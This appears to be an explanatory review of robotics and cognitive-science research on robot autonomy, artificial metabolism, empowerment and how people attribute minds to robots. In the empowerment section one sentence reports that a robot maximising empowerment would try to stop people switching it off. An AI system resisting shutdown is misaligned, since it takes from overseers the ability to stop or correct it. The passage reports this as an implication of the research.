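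Robots with an artificial metabolism seem closer to living organisms. EcoBot-II, a physical robot built by Chris Melhuish and colleagues, got its electricity from microbial fuel cells, in which microbes break down food and release electrical energy. In endurance tests it ran for 12 days. Froese and Ziemke agree with its builders that this is a symbiosis between microbes and a robot. The microbes are alive, but they power the robot without producing its parts.

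Ziemke then worked with Melhuish's group on simulated robots of this kind. In *Microbial fuel cell driven behavioral dynamics in robot simulations*, Montebelli, Lowe and colleagues (2010) used a genetic algorithm to adapt a robot that had to maintain the water at one electrode and the chemical energy in the food at the other. Both levels modulated the robot's behaviour and so helped select its actions. The researchers compared two strategies that kept the robot going, continuous activity and activity in pulses.

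In *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* (2010), Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues gave a simulated robot a task with two resources and let it evolve to combine what it saw with the state of its fuel cells. It developed rhythms that they describe as motivation-like. When they changed the metabolic constraints under which it had evolved, the robot coped less well and its ability to anticipate suffered, even when the new constraints were much milder. They conclude that grounding a robot's motivation is critical to adaptivity and cognition. The result also fits the more modest explanation that a controller tuned to one energy supply does badly with another.

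Both simulated robots meet the weak form of the adaptivity requirement, with limits that come from a model of a fuel cell. They lack constitutive autonomy for the same reason EcoBot-II does. Some newer modular robots can grow by taking modules from their surroundings or from other robots, and can shed broken ones. This is closer to what a cell does, but the robots don't make their own modules the way a cell makes its own molecules.

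Froese and Ziemke suggest another way of looking at EcoBot-II. If the robot gathered all its own food, its foraging would keep the microbes alive and the microbes would power its foraging. The autonomous system would then be this self-sustaining pattern of activity, not the robot. The phrase "at some level of description" permits this. But Froese and Ziemke admit that nobody yet knows how to identify an autonomous system outside chemistry, where there may be no membrane to look for. Their first requirement is therefore clear for molecules, but there is currently no test for applying it more broadly.

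### Empowerment as a motive from within

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose a way for artificial agents to meet both requirements without simulating biochemistry. Empowerment measures how much difference an agent's actions could make to what it senses next. Formally, it is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions A to its next sensor state S′:

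E = max I(S′; A)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about the resulting sensor state from knowing the action, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. If a robot can move in four directions and each leads to a different sensor reading, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it gets stuck so that every action leads to the same reading, its empowerment is zero. A robot that maximises empowerment tries to stay where its actions can lead to many different sensor readings, and it needs no particular task or outside reward to do so.

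Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment, where an agent has no influence over what it senses, as a kind of death, because the agent can't recover without help. By keeping its empowerment above zero, an agent preserves its ability to keep doing so, which they take to be the self-maintenance that Froese and Ziemke ask for. Guckelsberger and Salge note that a robot built this way would try to stop people from switching it off.

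Guckelsberger and Salge also concede that empowerment does not by itself make an agent's existence precarious, and that they have not shown that the agent would maintain a boundary of its own. These concessions cover most of what Froese and Ziemke would say in reply. The robot's loop preserves its ability to act but does not produce the robot, whereas a cell's loop produces the cell. Guckelsberger and Salge point out that a robot left switched off will eventually decay, but this is also true of furniture. An engineer could also install the opposite rule, and the robot would close off its options just as readily, as it would if the rule to stay on one half of the table were reversed.

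The proposal handles adaptivity better. Guckelsberger and Salge imagine an agent crossing a narrow bridge in high wind. The agent can't be partly damaged, only destroyed, but it can still treat the edge as worse than the middle because it is more likely to be blown off there. They conclude that sense-making doesn't strictly need adaptivity. But an agent that detects a dangerous tendency and moves away from it already does most of what Di Paolo meant by adaptivity.

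### Can skill replace self-production?

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë offer a more direct challenge, because their theory is about perceptual consciousness itself. They hold that seeing is a way of exploring the world, guided by practical knowledge of how sensations change with movement. For example, part of seeing a cup as round is knowing how its appearance would change if you walked around it. If perceptual consciousness consists of such skills, a robot that had them would be conscious no matter who made its parts.

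Froese and Ziemke answer that using a skill requires an agent who intends to do something, and that a loop between sensors and motors doesn't provide such an agent. They borrow Jonas's example of a target-seeking torpedo, which senses and steers but contains nothing whose purpose is to hit the ship. They think the skill theory is compatible with enactivism but needs a biological account of agency to support it.

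The torpedo is a fair counterexample to the idea that sensing and steering are enough for perception. But a defender of the skill theory can accept that perception needs an agent and still deny that the agent must produce its own body. Froese and Ziemke allow that an autonomous identity might arise in the patterns of a robot's behaviour, so a robot whose habits sustained one another might qualify as an agent without a metabolism. Reynolds and Baedke (2025) also argue that enactivism should moderate its commitment to autopoietic theory. Since the footnote in the 2009 paper doesn't claim to explain experience, the paper gives O'Regan and Noë a good reason to say more about agency but doesn't refute their account of consciousness.

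### What robots are good for

Ziemke's reasons for building robots do not depend on the robots having goals. *Embodied AI as science*, from 2004, distinguishes engineering from the scientific modelling of animals and people. An engineer needs a robot that works reliably in the physical world, so one or two successful tests are not enough, just as they would not be for an aircraft. In science, a single success can be valuable as proof that something is possible. For example, theorists had argued that neural networks could not show certain systematic patterns found in human thought, and researchers answered by building networks that did.

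The same paper defends simulated robots against colleagues who called them useless. A physical robot is the better model when researchers can test it in the animal's real surroundings, as they did when they took a robot model of desert ant navigation to the Tunisian desert. For more abstract questions, simulations are quicker and easier to repeat, and they let researchers evolve the robot's body shape as well.

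Ziemke's experiments with Dan-Anders Jirenhed and the neuroscientist Germund Hesslow follow this approach. Hesslow had proposed that thinking is simulated interaction with the world. The brain prepares an action without carrying it out, predicts what the senses would then register, and reacts to the prediction as if it were real. People can do something similar when they walk blindfolded. In an earlier study, participants who had first looked around a room walked to marked places and avoided obstacles almost as accurately as when they could see. The three researchers wanted to know whether a simple robot could also act on predicted sensor values.

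Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke's first attempt, reported in *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots* (2001), failed. They evolved a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot, to follow corridors and predict its next sensor readings. When they replaced the real readings with the robot's predictions for ten steps at a time, it missed turns or turned the wrong way. Its front sensors had such a short range that they were rarely active, so evolution favoured networks that predicted no change.

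Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, changed the sensor and the way they scored predictions. The new simulated robot drove around a square of four corridors. It could not detect the walls, only a rod beyond the end of each corridor, which it sensed from up to about 30 centimetres away. One network turned the sensor values into wheel speeds. The researchers evolved it first, using the score

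f = v_l + v_r − |v_l − v_r|

where v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels. This equals twice the speed of the slower wheel, so it rewards fast, straight driving. A second network then evolved to supply sensor values while the robot was "blindfolded". It received no credit for accuracy. The researchers judged it by the same score, according to how well the robot drove on the values it produced.

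The best robots drove a full lap blind on almost the same path as when they could see. The lap took more than 100 time steps and included four well-timed turns. Many other runs ended in a collision. In one, the robot turned too early, but when the researchers removed the walls, it traced the shape of the course quite accurately.

Surprisingly, the self-generated values looked nothing like the real ones in any of the successful networks. A seeing robot turned when it lost sight of a rod. Without that cue, a blind robot had to time its turns, so its self-generated values worked as a counter of how far it had gone. The existence proof is therefore narrower than the researchers had hoped. A network can guide a robot without current input, and it doesn't need to reproduce what the robot would have sensed to do so.

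Ziemke and colleagues doubted that this was simulation of perception in a strict sense. They found somewhat more similarity in the activity of the network's middle layer, and asked whether it made sense to call that activity perception. The 2009 requirements give a reason to say no, because the researchers had set the standard of success and a crash meant only a low score.

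## Why do people see minds in robots, and where does it mislead them?

Today's robots have no goals of their own by the standards Froese and Ziemke set out in 2009. People still have to step out of a robot's way, hand it things and guess what it will do next, and often the only practical way to do this is to treat it as if it wanted and knew things. Ziemke had warned in 2007 against inferring inner similarity from behaviour. In much of his later research, he studies how people interpret robots and whether their interpretations lead to good predictions.

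The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behavior "the intentional stance". You assume that something is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett's example was a chess computer. Its circuits have far too many variables for you to predict its next move from their physical state, and the best chess programs are too complex for even their designers to follow. But you can still work out which move would be best and expect the computer to make it. You can also say that a thermostat wants the room warmer, but you can predict what it will do just as well from the temperature at which it switches on.

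Such a prediction can succeed whether or not the system has a mind. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) complain that researchers kept confusing four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people believe that they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps people predict what a robot will do. Sam Thellman, a cognitive scientist at Linköping, began this research as Ziemke's doctoral student. The two often use Donald Duck as an example. Viewers understand that he chases the chipmunks because he is angry about stolen food, but they don't think he really has feelings. Thellman and Ziemke considered the question about prediction central, and in 2019 very few studies had addressed it.

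### A woman and a robot in the same kitchen

Earlier research gave two reasons why people might see minds in robots. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, people described moving circles and triangles as if the shapes had intentions, which suggests that the right kind of movement is enough. Brain imaging suggests that a humanlike body matters too. When people watched mouth movements by humans, monkeys and dogs, the same brain areas responded, but the response was weaker the less the animal resembled a human.

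In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) compared judgements about a person and a humanoid robot. Ninety Swedish-speaking university students filled in a questionnaire about an agent called Ellis, who was a woman for 47 of them and a robot for the other 43. Eight captioned pictures showed Ellis in a kitchen, for example mopping the floor, burning a cake or lying about having cooked the dinner. The students rated on seven-point scales how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was. They also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were, including conscious goals, temporary states and dispositions.

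Students gave the woman an average intentionality rating of 4.14 and the robot 4.16. They thought the robot had slightly less control over its behaviour (4.08 against 4.61), and the gap was especially large for lying and for being happy. About four-fifths of the comparisons between causes showed no significant difference. Most of the exceptions concerned goals and dispositions. The Swedish word for "disposition" can also mean a personality trait, which students may have been reluctant to ascribe to a robot.

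Thellman and colleagues also report "excellent" agreement among the students, with coefficients for intentionality of 0.99 for the woman and 0.97 for the robot. But these coefficients measure the reliability of the group's average, which rises with the number of people in the group. The standard conversion to agreement between individuals gives about 0.7 for the woman and 0.45 for the robot, so individual students differed much more about the robot than the published figures suggest.

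The captions are a bigger problem, because the word "lies" already implies that Ellis means to deceive someone. A student who rated the robot's lie as intentional may only have been reading the sentence correctly. Thellman and Ziemke themselves cite an experiment by Fiala and colleagues in which people could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it "identified" the location. People preferred "identified", which doesn't attribute a mental state to the robot.

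Pictures and captions also can't show how people cope in a live encounter, where they must predict movements, respond in time and recover from wrong guesses. The researchers planned to use films and then live interaction, but in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior* (2018), Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke again used images with brief descriptions, this time of cars with and without drivers.

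### Do people think the minds are real?

Mental-state attribution means describing or predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs, goals, perceptions or feelings to it. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 empirical studies of such attribution. People generally ascribed mental states more readily to robots than to computers, and most readily to humans, though this pattern seemed to depend on whether the machine interacted socially. A robot's behaviour and appearance both affected what people ascribed to it, so each of the two explanations has some support. The person's age and motivation also mattered.

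The review also found conflicts between studies that asked people for their views and studies that recorded their behaviour or brain activity. Poor measurement may explain some of these conflicts. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for sound questionnaires on mental states in humanoid robots. Only 11 papers qualified, and the field had no standard instrument.

Researchers also disagree about what attribution is. Datteri (2025) doubts that people can attribute a mental state to a robot without any commitment to that state being real. If attributing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it, someone who merely says "it thinks I'm in the way" hasn't necessarily attributed anything. This is partly a matter of definition, but it weakens the comparison with Donald Duck, because cartoon viewers know that somebody invented the character's mind, while a person who steps around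 a robot may have no settled view about whether its mind is real.

Datteri then joined Thellman, Ziemke and Klara Bergsten in asking people directly whether robots have thoughts and intentions. For *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten et al., 2026), they gave a questionnaire to 66 Swedish speakers, most of them young adults. Participants could answer yes (realism), no (anti-realism) or that they didn't know (agnosticism). They answered once for today's robots and once for robots in principle, including future ones.

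| Position | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | 3 (5%) | 12 (18%) |
| Agnostic | 16 (24%) | 20 (30%) |
| Anti-realist | 47 (71%) | 34 (52%) |

Anti-realists tended to argue, much as Ziemke does, that robots run programs and have no biological basis for thought. People who were realists about robots in principle thought science might one day reproduce the biological mechanisms of thinking, which is close to the artificial life Ziemke allowed for in 2003.

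Participants then rated statements about thinking, such as "Bacteria can think", and again chose a position on robots in principle. Sixty of the 66 kept their position. Thellman and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that the positions are real beliefs and not assumptions made for convenience. But people who answer the same question twice in one sitting may want to be consistent. The sample was also small, and the questions were about thoughts and intentions, so the answers don't show whether participants think a robot could feel anything.

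These results are compatible with the kitchen study. In *Social robots and the intentional stance*, Veit and Browning (2023) use Dennett's distinction to explain how people can regard a social robot as a designed object and still interact with it as if it were an agent. Someone can deny that the robot has intentions and still use the word "intentional" to distinguish its mopping from its breaking a glass.

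### What the robot knows about the ball

People can be clear that a robot has no mind and still predict its behaviour badly. To use the intentional stance, you need to know what the robot is trying to do and what it "believes", which depends on what its sensors have picked up. You have a fair idea of what another person has perceived because you know what human eyes and ears can do, but you often lack that knowledge about a robot. Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (2021), argue that this makes it hard to talk with a robot about objects or to adapt to events around both of you.

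Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, had already studied this problem using videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. Someone puts a ball into one of two baskets in front of Pepper, draws a curtain between Pepper and the baskets, and silently moves the ball to the other basket. The experimenter then asks Pepper where the ball is, and it answers by pointing. To predict where Pepper will point, a viewer has to decide whether it saw the move. Pepper should point to the new basket if it did, and to the old one if it still "believes" the ball is there. The researchers tracked participants' eyes to see which of Pepper's arms they looked at before Pepper moved.

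Thirty people watched a version with a blackout curtain. Only 13 looked at an arm in time, and 11 of those expected Pepper to choose the old basket. Another 30 watched a version with a transparent shower curtain. Ten looked in time, and four of those expected Pepper to choose the old basket and six the new one.

Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people tend to assume a robot perceives much as they do. The blackout result fits this conclusion, but it also fits the sensible belief that ordinary cameras can't see through thick cloth. The transparent result fits the conclusion less well, because anyone who assumed Pepper had human eyesight should have expected it to see the move. The researchers acknowledge that ten glances are too few to detect a moderate tendency. The safer conclusion is that many people didn't know what Pepper could see.

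Pepper had no working vision in the videos, so the researchers could choose what it appeared to see. They made it point correctly when the blackout curtain was used and wrongly when the transparent one was, and repeated the scene. The share of correct predictions rose from 26% on the first trial to 64% on the second, and stayed between 69% and 75% on the last three. People learned quickly, but learning one odd ability in one repeated scene is about the easiest version of this task.

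In another experiment, some participants first read a sentence about what the robot could or could not perceive. They made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63%), compared with 16 out of 36 (44%) for participants who read nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information might not help much. That is a pessimistic reading of so little data. The information did help significantly with the blackout curtain, and the overall difference would be useful in practice if it held up in a larger sample.

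### Understanding robots in traffic

In "Understanding Robots", a short 2020 article in Science Robotics, Ziemke argued that people need to understand a robot's intentions, at least roughly, to interact with it well. They need some idea of what it knows about its surroundings and what it plans to do.

In traffic, for example, pedestrians and cyclists often look for a driver's eyes. In ELLIIT's *Robots becoming part of everyday life*, Ziemke asks whether a cyclist, a child or an older person would expect a bus to see them and stop when it has no driver to make eye contact with. His example was a bus that ran at walking pace around the Linköping campus. A faster bus would need longer to brake, so a wrong guess about what it will do would be more dangerous.

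People explain what automated vehicles do by referring to purposes. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) reports two surveys by another research group. In one, 54 people explained what automated cars were doing in 14 driving scenarios. In the other, 356 people rated the explanations for complexity, quality and trustworthiness, and preferred those that mentioned a purpose, such as "it changed lanes to get past the lorry", to those that described what would have happened under other circumstances, such as "it would have stayed in its lane if the lorry had been faster". The more an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose, the better and more trustworthy people found it. It made no difference whether they thought a person or a computer was driving.

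People evidently think in terms of purposes even about a machine that looks nothing like a person, such as a car. But the participants were judging explanations of what a car had done, which is easier than predicting what it will do next. They may also have had the designers' or passengers' purposes in mind. Understanding the car's purpose also isn't enough for a pedestrian, who can be right that a car "wants" to avoid hitting people and still step in front of one that hasn't detected her.

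*Understanding Sophia?*, which cites Thellman and Ziemke's work, asks whether it is possible to understand robots in this way. If understanding means sharing another subject's point of view, Ziemke's own theory suggests that it isn't. But the pedestrian only needs to know whether the car will stop.

### What a human shape suggests

Ziemke and Thill (2014) return to the contrast between living and manufactured bodies in *Robots are not Embodied!*, where they treat it as a problem for social robots. A humanlike form encourages people to assume that the robot shares the experiences that normally go with such a body. For example, a humanoid robot can say that it is tired even when its battery is full, whereas a person who says so draws on a lifetime of effort and sleep.

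*Turning away from an anthropocentric view on robotics* (2018) credits Ziemke and Thill with pointing out that our idea of embodiment affects the role we imagine for robots in society. Someone who thinks a humanlike body is enough for embodiment will find it natural to picture a humanoid as a companion or colleague, while someone who thinks embodiment requires life will see the same body as a misleading cue. The paper also argues that robots will help us more if their understanding of the world fits what their own bodies can and cannot do.

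In *Social Situatedness*, Lindblom and Ziemke related humanoid robots to the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued in the 1920s that individual intelligence needs a social and cultural setting to develop. In Vygotsky's best-known example, an infant reaches for something too far away, an adult takes the movement as a request and fetches the object, and the infant gradually learns to point. The adult sees an intention to communicate that the infant doesn't yet have, and responding to it helps the infant develop one. People who treat a robot as a partner might teach it gestures in a similar way. But the infant wanted the object before anyone interpreted its reach, and on Ziemke's account today's robots have no such wants.

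### Robots in autism therapy

The DREAM project tried to use people's responses to a humanoid robot to develop robot-assisted therapy for children with autism. It brought together six European universities and ended in 2019. Ziemke was one of the researchers and co-authored the paper that presented the project's public dataset, which covers 61 children and more than 3,000 therapy sessions. Both groups of children followed the same kind of behavioural therapy. About half the children worked with Nao, a small humanoid robot, under a therapist's supervision, and the others worked directly with a therapist.

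According to ELLIIT, Ziemke and his colleagues showed that social robots can be useful in such therapy. This is a modest result, since a robot can be useful without being better than a therapist. Because therapists supervised the robot sessions, the comparison also can't show what a robot would achieve alone. Children also need to apply what they practise with a robot when they deal with people. Even a clear benefit wouldn't prove that the children saw a mind in Nao, because it could come from the robot's movements being simpler and easier to repeat than a person's.

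### Easy interaction and inflated expectations

In his interview with ELLIIT, Ziemke says designers want people to enjoy using robots and AI and to deal with them much as they would with another person, but not to expect human abilities that the machines lack. These aims conflict because the features that encourage this kind of interaction often also create false expectations. When a robot turns its head towards you, you know it is your turn to speak, but you may also assume it can see you.

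In a current project with the design researcher Mattias Arvola, education researchers and schools in Norrköping, Ziemke is exploring how social robots might interest 10- and 11-year-olds in reading. A robot that talks about a story as if it had enjoyed it would probably be better company than one that recites facts about the plot, but it would also mislead a child about what the robot experiences.

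Such mistakes may often be harmless or even helpful. Sofia Thunberg, another of Ziemke's doctoral students, spent nine months studying robot cats in care homes for people with dementia, with positive results. If a resident feels calmer with a purring robot on her lap, correcting her beliefs about it would do little good. Papagni (2022) argues in *Explainable artificial agents* that attributing intentions to machines is ethical as long as it is clear that they are artificial, and that the machines should offer explanations that help people interpret them appropriately.

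It is hard to say whether a robot cat meets Papagni's condition when the person holding it has dementia. The condition is easy to meet for most other people, but meeting it doesn't prevent the mistakes that Thellman and Ziemke studied. Anyone could see that Pepper was a machine, but knowing this didn't help them judge whether it could see through a curtain. The call for explanations is more useful here, if the explanations cover what a particular machine can detect. Overestimating a robot cat does a resident little harm, but a cyclist could be killed if she wrongly assumes that a bus has detected her.
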